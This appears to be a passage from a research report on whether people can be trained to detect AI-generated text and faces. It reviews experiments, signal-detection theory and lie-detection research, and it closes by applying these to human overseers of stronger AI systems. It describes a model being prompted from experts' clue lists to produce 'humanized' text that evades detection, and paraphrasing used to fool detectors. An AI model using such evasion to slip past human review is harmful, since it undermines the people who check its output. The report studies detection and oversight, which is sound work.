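In Chen and colleagues' data, the skill of spotting synthetic faces seems to have transferred almost completely from StyleGAN3, which made all the synthetic faces in the lessons, to StyleGAN2. After the first lesson, d′ rose by about 0.45 for StyleGAN2 and about 0.40 for StyleGAN3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill did not carry over properly, because people caught far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces. But those faces were also much harder for them before training, so the improvement is a better measure of transfer. This is still limited evidence of transfer, since the two generators belong to the same family and learned from the same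 collection of photographs.

Training on one generator's faces might transfer to other generators, because any generator learns what is common in its training data, so its faces should tend towards the average. But people's impressions of the faces may differ from one generator to the next. Ivory and colleagues' participants rated faces from Adobe Firefly as slightly more distinctive than real ones, so someone who had learned from StyleGAN that distinctive faces are human would have applied the wrong rule to them.

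People may also do well with other cues. In a study by Sulimani and colleagues, participants were right about 65% of the time without training. Most said they had looked at skin texture and the lack of blemishes, and very few mentioned symmetry or overall balance. Training in global impressions could add to what such people already do, or distract them from a cue that works.

Lessons on spotting errors have a more immediate problem, since newer generators make fewer errors. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das found that American adults identify pictures from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Untrained people in Geissler and colleagues' two experiments caught 61% and 68% of the fakes, so the test pictures were probably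 easier to spot than those people now see online, and the same five hints may well help less today.

Training on images may not help people judge video or sound. Knowing to look for merged fingers and garbled lettering does not help with a cloned voice, and Geissler and colleagues warn that people who have learned to judge pictures may feel falsely secure about other media. Yildirim notes that the training in global impressions is also untested on fake video and audio. It might partly carry over to video, where viewers can still judge a face as a whole, but the trainees rated only still faces, not changing expressions.

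## People who bring long experience: chatbot users, super-recognizers and analysts

The lessons described so far took an hour at most. Some people enter an experiment with months or years of related practice. They edit chatbots' prose for a living, recognise faces unusually well, or assess images for a government. Their results give some idea of what long practice can achieve, although no experimenter assigned them to it.

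### Editors who work with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, most of them under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. The freelancers had to label every article as human-written or machine-generated, rate their confidence and explain their answer in a paragraph. They had no training and never learned which answers were right.

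Five freelancers judged the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four did barely better than chance. They labeled 57% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited machine-generated text every day, was almost always right.

The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth, recruiting ten who often used language models, had edited the models' output and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each first judged five articles that most of the original freelancers had got wrong. Five of the ten recruits got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles. Four of these five people reached the required 90%, and they and the original top scorer became the study's "experts".

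So the experts were frequent users whom the researchers had selected for accuracy. Six of the ten frequent users they recruited did not qualify. Some of the six may have been good judges, since a person who is right 80% of the time will fail a five-question test like this about once in four attempts. But the study doesn't show how well frequent users do on average.

Selection also inflates the experts' scores on the first 60 articles, because they had to score well on those to join. It does not affect their scores on the other 240, which they judged afterwards. The table gives each expert's hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. The last two columns are for o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study.

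| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, "humanized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Expert 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Expert 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Expert 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Expert 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
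| Majority of the five | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The majority vote of the experts was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which o1-pro had written. Individual experts were less reliable. On the 240 later articles, four were right between 85% and 97% of the time, and Expert 3 was right 76% of the time. Voting helped so much because the experts relied on different clues and so made different mistakes.

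### The clues they named

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things. Other common clues were flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Only Expert 1 noticed the names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

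The four freelancers who did badly also had theories, but most were wrong. They suspected any fancy or uncommon word, took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and believed that people write more grammatically than machines do. The readers Jakesch and colleagues tested had made the same mistakes about long words and grammar. The experts knew which words to suspect and that people make more grammatical errors than machines. These stated reasons fit the results, though the reasons people give are not always the real ones.

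The experts' knowledge was partly specific to the models they had used. Expert 2 relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In the test with Claude's articles, this expert's hit rate fell to 80% and the false-alarm rate rose to 30%. Three other experts who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so most of what they had learned from one company's model worked on another's.

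The experts caught about as many of GPT-4o's articles after it had reworded them one sentence at a time, a common way to evade detection software. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of explanations, compared with 70% for the original articles, probably because GPT-4o added more of the words it overuses when it reworded them.

To make the test harder, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to list the clues they looked for. They combined the lists into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. Four of the experts still caught between 87% and 100% of these "humanized" articles. But the experts were less confident, and Expert 1 now called 23% of the human articles machine-generated.

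Expert 3 caught none of them. This expert had done very well with GPT-4o and Claude but took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The expert never cited informality in explanations for Claude's articles or the paraphrased ones, but did so in two-thirds of those for o1-pro's articles and 83% of those for the humanized ones. This clue had rarely mattered with earlier models, and without feedback the expert had no way to learn that it was badly misleading with o1-pro.

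The researchers also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and had it judge all 300 articles, which roughly tests whether the experts' knowledge still works once written down. With the guidebook, the hit rate rose from 71% to 76% and the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 8.7%, so d′ stayed at about 2.1. When GPT-4o also had to explain its answers, the guidebook raised the hit rate from 42% to 78% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 11%, and d′ again hardly changed. In both cases the guidebook mostly made the model more likely to answer "machine". Testing the guidebook on the four freelancers who had done badly would have shown more about teaching people, but the researchers did not do this.

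### Whether using chatbots creates the skill

These results are good evidence that people can learn to recognise machine-made articles. The experts must have learned that GPT-4o overuses "testament", and as far as anyone knows they did so without a teacher, plausibly through their work. A person who asks a chatbot for a draft knows where it came from, so someone who edits such drafts for months has in effect studied far more labelled examples than any of the training experiments provided.

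The study did not assign the experts to use chatbots, so it cannot show that using them caused the skill. People who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to get work editing a chatbot's output. But being good with prose does not seem to be enough, since three of the four freelancers who did badly also worked with text, one as a writer, one as a copywriter and tutor, and one in transcription and editing. Frequent use is not enough either, because the fourth used chatbots every day, though not for writing. The skill may come from writing with chatbots, but four people are too few to tell. A better test would recruit editors who don't use chatbots, randomly assign half of them to write with one for several months, and test everyone before and after.

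In the Czech feedback experiment by Milička and colleagues, people who said they used AI more often were no more accurate, which gives no support to the idea that use alone helps. But the estimates are imprecise. Without feedback, the confidence interval allows a difference of about 20 percentage points between people who never used AI and people who used it every day, which is still much smaller than the gap between Russell's experts and the other freelancers. The two studies may not conflict, because Milička and colleagues asked about any use of AI, including uses that involve no writing, and their passages were about a seventh as long as the articles in Russell's study.

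Long experience of human writing also has limits. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study in which teachers judged essays by learners of English. Experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays but could not classify weak ones correctly, apparently because they did not realise that a model can write badly when asked to.

Knowing about fake news may help even less than it seems to. Loth and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about it judged the source of news fragments more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But nearly all the fragments were machine-made, so these people may have scored well just because they were more suspicious and so more inclined to answer "machine".

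### Super-recognizers

James Dunn of UNSW Sydney and colleagues tested whether super-recognizers, who are very good with real faces, can also spot synthetic ones. They showed 200 faces to 36 super-recognizers and 89 other volunteers. Half the faces were photographs of White adults, and half were synthetic faces of matching gender, posture and expression. The researchers had screened out obvious flaws. The super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and the other volunteers 50.7%, according to PsyPost. For judges with no bias, those scores would mean a d′ of about 0.37 and 0.04.

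The synthetic faces were unusually average, and super-recognizers tended to call a face synthetic when it was very average and symmetrical. The other volunteers did not use this cue and went by age instead. They often took older-looking faces for real ones, which led to errors. Their neglect of averageness fits other evidence, cited by Ivory and colleagues, that a synthetic face's averageness does not reliably predict how real it looks to people.

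Super-recognizers were also more often right when they were confident, while the other volunteers' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognizers raised accuracy significantly, but pooling the other volunteers' answers made no difference. Pooling cancels errors that differ from person to person and keeps whatever people share. The super-recognizers shared a weak but valid cue that the other volunteers lacked.

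The super-recognizers had no lesson, so their scores measure how far a talent for real faces carries over to synthetic ones, not how well the skill can be trained. Gilbert (2026), in the university's announcement, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, nevertheless takes their small advantage as a sign that the skill is hard to train. When Gray and colleagues gave super-recognizers a lesson, it helped them. Dawel, a co-author of Dunn's study, and other colleagues got a much larger gain from ordinary people by having them rate symmetry, proportion and similar qualities. If ordinary people can learn in an hour to use roughly the cue that super-recognizers use unprompted, the small advantage is weak evidence of how far training can go.

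Some ordinary volunteers beat some super-recognizers, and Dunn suggests in Gilbert's announcement that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" whose methods others could learn. The overlap is weak evidence that such people exist, because if all 89 ordinary volunteers had guessed on all 200 faces, the luckiest would typically have scored about 59%, more than the average super-recognizer. The researchers would need to retest the top scorers on new faces to know whether any of them have a special talent.

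### Intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 intelligence analysts employed by the US government, whose mistakes could have serious consequences. Each analyst judged 40 pictures of people, from close-up portraits to candid group scenes, then had a 30-minute lesson from an expert and judged 40 more. The synthetic pictures came from diffusion models such as Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

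The analysts had no visible advantage over the public before the lesson, scoring about as well as members of the public had on the larger collection from which the pictures came. Experience in digital forensics may have helped somewhat, since analysts who had done it were right about 74% of the time, compared with 63% for those who never had. Each of these figures is based on only ten or twenty people.

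The lesson covered errors in anatomy, style, physics, cultural detail and how objects work. Unlike most of the lessons on faces, it also covered real photographs. The expert showed that these can have flaws too, such as compression damage, and told analysts to ask whether a picture showed anything that generators usually can't produce.

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), but the published coefficients imply a smaller gain. The coefficients also imply that the gain came mostly from generated images, whereas Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 14.2 points on real images and a statistically insignificant 4 points on generated ones. A gain mainly on real images would be unusual, because most earlier lessons helped people catch fakes and either left their judgment of real pictures unchanged or made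 it worse.

### Recalculating the analysts' gain

The following recalculation is this report's own. Kamali and colleagues divided the pictures into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts, called AB, judged set A before the lesson and set B after it. The other group, BA, judged them in the opposite order. The researchers then fitted this model:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × BA + β₂ × Post + β₃ × (BA × Post)

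BA is 1 for analysts in the BA group and 0 for the others. Post is 1 for answers given after the lesson and 0 for earlier ones. Kamali and colleagues took β₃, the coefficient on the interaction between BA and Post, as the effect of training.

To see what β₃ measures, let a be the accuracy of untrained analysts on set A, b their accuracy on set B, and t the gain from training. If the groups are equally able and training helps both alike, their average scores are:

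| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Group AB | a | b + t |
| Group BA | b | a + t |

Group AB changes by b + t − a, which is β₂. Group BA changes by a + t − b. The interaction is the difference between the two changes:

β₃ = (a + t − b) − (b + t − a) = 2(a − b)

The training effect, t, has cancelled out. What remains is twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets. To recover t, one has to average the two changes instead of subtracting them:

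t = ½ [(b + t − a) + (a + t − b)] = β₂ + ½β₃

This formula still gives the average gain if training helped one group more than the other. Applied to the published coefficients, it gives:

| | β₂ | β₃ | Gain from training, β₂ + ½β₃ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.01 | 0.09 | 5.5 points | 2 to 9 |
| Real images | −0.04 | 0.14 | 3 points | −4 to 10 |
| Generated images | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8 points | 3 to 13 |

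The intervals are half as wide as the published ones for β₃, because the average of two independent changes has half the standard error of their difference. The published coefficients have only two decimal places, so every figure could be off by a fraction of a point.

One can check this by comparing analysts who judged the same set with and without training. Untrained analysts were right 72% of the time on set A and 68% on set B, while trained analysts were right 78% and 73% of the time. Kamali and colleagues give a predicted accuracy of 82% after training, which neither group reached on either set. Set A was four or five points easier, a gap that can easily arise when researchers divide about 100 pictures at random.

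The portrait result is a clearer sign that β₃ does not measure training. Analysts were right about 69% of the time on portraits before the lesson, and the paper reports a gain of 39.8 points, which would take them to 109%. If β₃ reflects difficulty, the portraits in set A were about 20 points easier than those in set B, which is quite possible with only about a dozen in each.

The paper's own signal detection analysis also supports the smaller estimate. It averages over the two groups, which largely cancels differences between the sets, and it found that d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) while c fell by 0.12 (p = 0.23). The recalculated gains imply that d′ rose by about 0.39 and c fell by about 0.11. The headline gains would imply that d′ rose by about 0.6 and c rose by about 0.15, meaning analysts had become less inclined to call pictures fake.

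The lesson worked, raising d′ from about 1.1 to about 1.5 with little change in bias. But like other lessons, it helped mainly with generated images, and there is no clear evidence that it helped analysts recognise real ones. It probably did little harm there, which is better than the loss of trust that Rehman and colleagues found. Analysts with no forensics experience gained most, at 9.2 points, compared with 5.4 for those with up to a year and 2.0 for those with more. The average gain across these similarly sized groups is again about 5.5 points.

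No group of analysts took both tests without a lesson, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers tested analysts only straight after the lesson.

### Readers who accuse authors

Participants in all these experiments are told that some of the items come from machines. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for readers raising the question unprompted in 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books three stars or fewer. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as suspecting that AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, from computer security to gardening.

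Readers of books about generative AI probably use chatbots more than most people do, so some of them may have recognised a chatbot's style, as Russell's experts did. More of these books may also be machine-made, or the subject may make readers think of AI. Dibia found some support for the last two explanations. Self-published books, which are more likely to contain machine-made text, attracted more suspicion. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those about books on AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those about books on non-technical subjects. Nobody knows which of the books AI wrote, so the hit rate cannot be calculated.

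Reviews of older books allow a rough estimate of false alarms, since a book published before 2023 is very unlikely to contain ChatGPT's writing. Dibia's figures imply that such books received 223 of the reviews, and that two of these (about 1%) accused the book of being AI-generated, compared with about 5% for newer books. The two accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, so both accusations were certainly false. The true false-alarm rate is probably higher, because many reviews of the older books must date from before ChatGPT existed, when hardly anyone would have thought of AI.

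The reviewers' reasons were mostly weak. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven offered no evidence and 15 rested mainly on prose style or shallow content. Only seven rested mainly on something more concrete, such as an apparently AI-generated picture in a colouring book or an author who did not seem to exist. Several reviewers sometimes accused the same book, but they may have agreed because they shared a bad rule. Four reviewers accused a guide to a computer security exam without citing concrete evidence, and such guides are formulaic even when people write them.

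Four reviewers based their accusation on poor grammar or editing, whereas Russell's experts took flawless grammar as a sign of a machine. Dibia suggests that cheaper or older models may have written some of these books, in which case the reviewers could be right. But the readers studied by Jakesch and colleagues also took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, and they were wrong. Reviewers seldom find out whether a machine wrote the book, so someone who relies on a misleading clue can go on accusing human authors for years.

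## What theory allows feedback to teach

Even a learner who is told the right answer after every judgment can improve only to a limited extent. The machine-made items have to differ from the human ones, the learner has to see enough labelled items to notice how, and the differences have to last long enough to be worth learning.

### How much the items differ

Any way of judging texts amounts to a set of texts, A, that the judge would call machine-made. Let M(A) be the probability that a text from the machine falls in this set, and H(A) the probability that a human text does. M(A) is then the judge's hit rate and H(A) the false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of machine and human texts,

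accuracy = ½ M(A) + ½ [1 − H(A)] = ½ [1 + M(A) − H(A)]

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that M(A) − H(A) can take for any choice of A. It is 0 if the machine and the humans produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. So no judge can have an accuracy above

½ (1 + TV)

A judge reaches this limit by answering "machine" for exactly the texts that the machine is more likely than a human to produce. If TV is 0.3, the best possible judge is right 65% of the time, and training cannot raise that figure. For an unbiased judge, 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77.

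Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to argue that detection must get harder as models improve. They worked with a measure called AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher "machine" score than a random human text. This is the same as accuracy on pairs. They proved that it cannot exceed

½ + TV − ½ TV²

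which is 75.5% when TV is 0.3. The demands are much stricter for a teacher who wants to catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing fewer than 1% of honest students. That requires a TV of at least 0.89.

These limits are not in dispute, but the argument also assumes that better models write more like people, and the evidence for that is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an artificial language and found that larger networks came closer to it. They found the same pattern when they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web pages, after sorting the whole vocabulary into just five groups of words. This sorting hides most of the differences between texts, so the true distances are larger and may not shrink in the same way as models grow. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate text. Later chatbots were trained further to give helpful answers, which can make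 their prose less like ordinary human writing.

Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, goes further and calls perfect detection mathematically impossible. His proof depends on machine text becoming identical to human text, and his comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is only an analogy.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, 2023) replied that even a small difference is enough if the judge sees more text. Suppose a feature appears in 65% of a machine's posts and 35% of a person's, a TV of 0.3 for this feature. A judge who sees one post from an account is right 65% of the time. A judge who sees nine independent posts and goes with the majority is right 83% of the time, and 94% of the time with 25. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between two collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially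 fast as n grows. If single texts differ by a small distance δ, the number needed for a given level of performance grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples the number.

Their experiments show effects in the direction the theory predicts, but the sizes are less convincing. They estimated that the best possible AUROC is 58% for a detector that uses single words and 97% for one that uses runs of six words. But they used only about 500 passages of each kind, in which most runs of six words occur once, so two sets of human passages would also have looked very different by this measure. Giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a second independent passage should raise it only to about 81%, so something else probably contributed.

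A longer text helps in the same way as more texts, but less than its length suggests, because sentences on one topic resemble one another. Chakraborty and colleagues account for this in a second theorem, where the number of sentences needed increases with how much they depend on one another. More text is not always available. An investigator can collect hundreds of posts from a suspicious account, but a teacher may have only one essay.

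Editing can also remove the differences between machine and human text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) proves that enough editing can make machine text match some human source exactly, so that no test can tell them apart. The amount of editing needed depends on the text that is the strongest sign of the machine. If the machine is five times as likely to produce that text as the most similar human source is, an editor has to replace the machine's output 80% of the time.

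Sadasivan and colleagues are right that a small distance between human and machine text makes single texts hard to judge, but more text can make up for it, as Chakraborty and colleagues show. Good detectors help to measure how large that distance, the total variation (TV), is today. A detector's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate can never exceed TV, so it gives a minimum for TV. In the collection that Desai and colleagues assembled, the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. TV for these documents is therefore about 0.97 or more, and the best possible judge would be right over 98% of the time. Three years after Sadasivan and colleagues' paper, detection still works on long, unedited documents. It is harder when people and models share the work. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised nearly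 all the fully machine-written ones but only 81% of those in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, sometimes changing very few words.

Desai and colleagues also show that a judge can miss much of the information a document contains about who wrote it. GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose in 55% of 860 documents, and Fable 5.2 was right in 94% of the same documents.

The same reasoning applies to the experiments on people. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a statistical model separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, which implies a TV of at least 0.85. For the short profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' study, the rule about nonsense and repetition implies a TV of only about 0.18, though a better rule might have shown more. A person's limit is lower than the text's because it depends on the differences the person notices and remembers. Training can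 raise that limit by directing their attention to a real difference they had missed.

### How many labelled items a learner needs

Feedback provides labelled items, from which the learner has to work out what distinguishes the two classes. Suppose a cue appears in 60% of machine-made items and 40% of human ones, and the learner sees n items of each class. On average the learner will find a difference of 0.2 between the two shares, but chance will move it up or down. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is

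√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.4 × 0.6/n) = √(0.48/n)

By convention, researchers take a difference seriously once it is about twice its standard error. Setting 0.2 = 2√(0.48/n) gives n = 48, so the learner needs 48 labelled items of each class, or 96 in all. Even then, about half of learners will, by chance, see a difference below that threshold. For four in five learners to pass it, each would need about 97 items of each class.

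The number depends heavily on the strength of the cue:

| Machine-made items with the cue | Human items with the cue | Accuracy from the cue alone | Labelled items needed of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 11 |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 48 |
| 55% | 45% | 55% | 198 |
| 10% | 1% | 54.5% | 50 |

The cue in the last row resembles a visible error such as a mismatched earring. It is ten times as common in synthetic faces as in real ones, so it is good evidence when it appears. But it appears so rarely that a learner needs about 50 faces of each kind to discover it, and then gains less than five points of accuracy. This is a good reason to tell people about such errors rather than let them discover the errors themselves.

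The same formula gives the weakest cue that would reach two standard errors in each feedback experiment. If the cue is present in one class as often as it is absent from the other, its frequencies in the two classes must differ by at least √[2/(n + 2)].

| Experiment | Labelled items of each class, per person | Weakest cue that reaches two standard errors | Result of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues | 5 | 77% against 23% | No gain |
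| Jakesch and colleagues | about 6 | 75% against 25% | No clear gain |
| Milička and colleagues | 17, in pairs | 66% against 34% | 65% right, against 55% without feedback |
| Nightingale and Farid | 64 | 59% against 41% | No improvement during the test |

Jakesch and colleagues' participants had little chance of learning much. The rule about nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time. A person would need to see about 63 profiles of each class, ten times as many as anyone saw, before a rule that good stood two standard errors above chance. Their result is good evidence that a dozen corrections are too few for text of this kind, but it cannot show what a few hundred would do.

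In the Czech experiment, GPT-4o's passage was easier to read in about 70% of pairs. A cue that strong takes about 21 pairs to reach two standard errors from chance, close to the 17 scored pairs that people saw. Most of them also had the advantage of paying attention to readability from the start, which the calculation leaves out.

The calculation assumes that the learner is watching a single feature. Someone who watches one 60/40 cue over only six items of each class has about a 75% chance of learning correctly which class it indicates. A group of such learners would average 55% accuracy, a small but real gain after 12 items. But a face or a profile has dozens of features, and among 20 useless ones, about one will differ between the classes by two standard errors by chance. To keep the risk of any false discovery near 5%, the learner has to require a difference of about three standard errors,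 which for a 60/40 cue takes 108 items of each class. People don't keep such counts in their heads, so they probably need more items than that.

The number of trials cannot explain Nightingale and Farid's result. Their participants saw 64 faces of each kind, enough to find a cue slightly weaker than 60/40, and StyleGAN2 faces contain much stronger cues. Dawel and colleagues' trainees apparently saw only about 48 faces of each kind but improved far more, probably because they had six features to watch instead of dozens.

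### Whether the differences last

Outside the laboratory, people learn over months or years, and psychologists have long disagreed about when such experience makes intuition reliable. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how often experts go wrong, and Gary Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions at a glance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

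Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they had used. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to create a course for new nurses. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because large-scale historical developments are too complex to forecast.

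The psychologist Robin Hogarth similarly distinguishes kind learning environments from wicked ones. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment, as it is for a weather forecaster, and missing or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment involves an early 20th-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients would soon develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

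By this standard, the feedback experiments were kind, because people learned the right answer at once and the same generator made the items throughout. Ordinary readers seldom find out whether something was machine-made, and what they do learn is biased. For example, an editor who rejects clumsy machine-written submissions may hear some writers admit to using a machine, but never hears about the skilful ones that were accepted. The editor therefore becomes more confident that machine-written text is clumsy.

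Reliable labels would solve that problem, but new generators arrive every few months, so the first condition, regularity, fails. Each generator may leave plenty of valid cues, but they can disappear or reverse with the next one. This also shortens the opportunity to learn. Suppose a reader gets one reliable label a week, alternating between human and machine texts, and a new generator resets the cues every six months. The reader sees 13 texts of each class per generator. Only a cue that appears in at least 68% of one class and at most 32% of the other would show a difference of two standard errors before the next reset.

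Some of a company's style carries over when it releases a new model. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to name the company behind a machine-written text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right one for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and did as well with two models released after it. It could not have learned from those two models, so it must have recognised style that carried over from earlier releases. But a style can also change suddenly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to the Chinese company Moonshot. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's next release, K3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suspect that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's output.

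The training experiments show the same mixture. Most of Russell and colleagues' expert readers coped well with a new model, but one went from excellent to useless because informality no longer indicated a human writer. Rehman and colleagues' trainees improved on GAN faces but not on diffusion faces, which they already recognised nine times in ten. Kahneman and Klein call this patchiness fractionated expertise and consider it normal among professionals. Experts often can't tell whether a case is within their competence, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one.

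People would also have to keep practicing. In Geissler and colleagues' experiments, two weeks later participants had lost much of what they gained from the picture lesson, which is sooner than most generators go out of date.

### The older record on lies

Psychologists have tried to teach people to detect lies for much longer than to detect machine-made text. In both tasks, a judge chooses between two classes using faint and unreliable signs, and untrained people are about equally bad at both. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a bias towards believing people.

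Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group. On average, trained people scored 0.33 standard deviations higher in overall accuracy than untrained people (g = 0.33), a small to medium effect. In the 11 studies that scored lies and truths separately, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and the recognition of truths by only 0.06.

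Most of these lessons taught signs of lying. When a lesson taught signs of honesty instead, people improved only at recognizing truths. People apparently became more inclined to give whichever answer the lesson had taught them to look for, much as the lessons on errors in synthetic faces led people to see errors in real ones.

Lessons in detecting lies had larger effects when they covered what people say, such as how much detail a story contains. Feedback alone had only a small effect, as did lessons on body language, tone of voice, or several kinds of sign at once. Feedback has also done poorly at teaching people to recognize most machine-made text.

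Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, argues that training people to detect lies mostly makes them cynical. In earlier pooled data he cites, trained people recognised 55% of lies and 56% of truths, compared with 49% and 58% for untrained people. From these figures, d′, a measure of how well people tell lies from truths, was about 0.18 without training and 0.28 with it. About four of the six extra percentage points on lies came from trained people being more willing to answer "lie".

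Levine and colleagues tested this in 2005 by giving some people a placebo, a lesson on signs that have nothing to do with lying. In the first experiment, the placebo group did better than people with no lesson, and people taught the supposedly valid signs did worst. The researchers found that three of the four supposedly valid signs were more common in the test recordings when people told the truth. They later taught people the signs actually present in the recordings. This group got 58% right, compared with 56% for a placebo group and 50% for people with no lesson. Real and placebo lessons both made people much more likely to answer "lie".

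None of the training experiments on text and images described above included a placebo lesson of this kind. Some of the reported gains may come from participants looking longer or trying harder because they have just had a lesson. A comparison with people who learn a list of made-up errors would show how large this effect is.

The reversal in Levine's experiment fits a wider pattern. He describes an analysis of 125 research reports in which the signs measured in a typical study separated lies from truths with about 68% accuracy. But the useful signs differed from one study to the next, and few held up when other researchers tested them again. Levine thinks part of the 68% is an illusion, because researchers chose the best combination of signs after seeing the data. The rest probably reflects real differences specific to particular speakers and situations. So someone who learns to read one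 set of liars is like someone who has learned the habits of a single generator.

Knowing the signs may not be enough either. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, older adults got better at recognising the facial and verbal signs they had studied but no better at detecting lies. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs were slightly better at recognising truths but not lies.

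Other researchers think Levine's conclusion is too broad. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* objects that the pessimistic analyses rely on data mostly from 1970 to 1997, when researchers concentrated on body language and voice, and leave out dozens of later studies on the content of people's stories. Levine himself favours methods based on content. He cites a trial at international airports in which security agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the passengers with false stories, while agents trained to question passengers about their stories caught about two-thirds. Questioning people also produces new evidence, and someone judging a finished text or picture cannot get evidence that way.

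Feedback could help people detect machine-made items much more than it has helped them detect lies, for as long as the cues stay the same. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, people seldom rely on the wrong signs of lying, and they do badly mainly because the signs themselves are weak. If so, they already judge lies almost as well as the available information allows, and feedback can improve their judgments only a little. Readers of GPT-4o's Czech and viewers of StyleGAN2 faces did far worse than the available information allowed, and some of the cues they relied on led them to the wrong answer.

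## Evidence on overseers who judge the work of stronger systems

Participants in the experiments so far had to say whether a person or a machine made an item. An overseer deciding whether to accept an AI system's output usually knows its source already and has to judge whether it is wrong. Recognizing chatbot prose helps little with this, because a chatbot's right and wrong answers read much alike. Knowing that a human wrote something wouldn't show that it was correct either, since people also make mistakes.

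The same statistics apply here. A hit is a flawed output that the overseer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound output that the overseer rejects.

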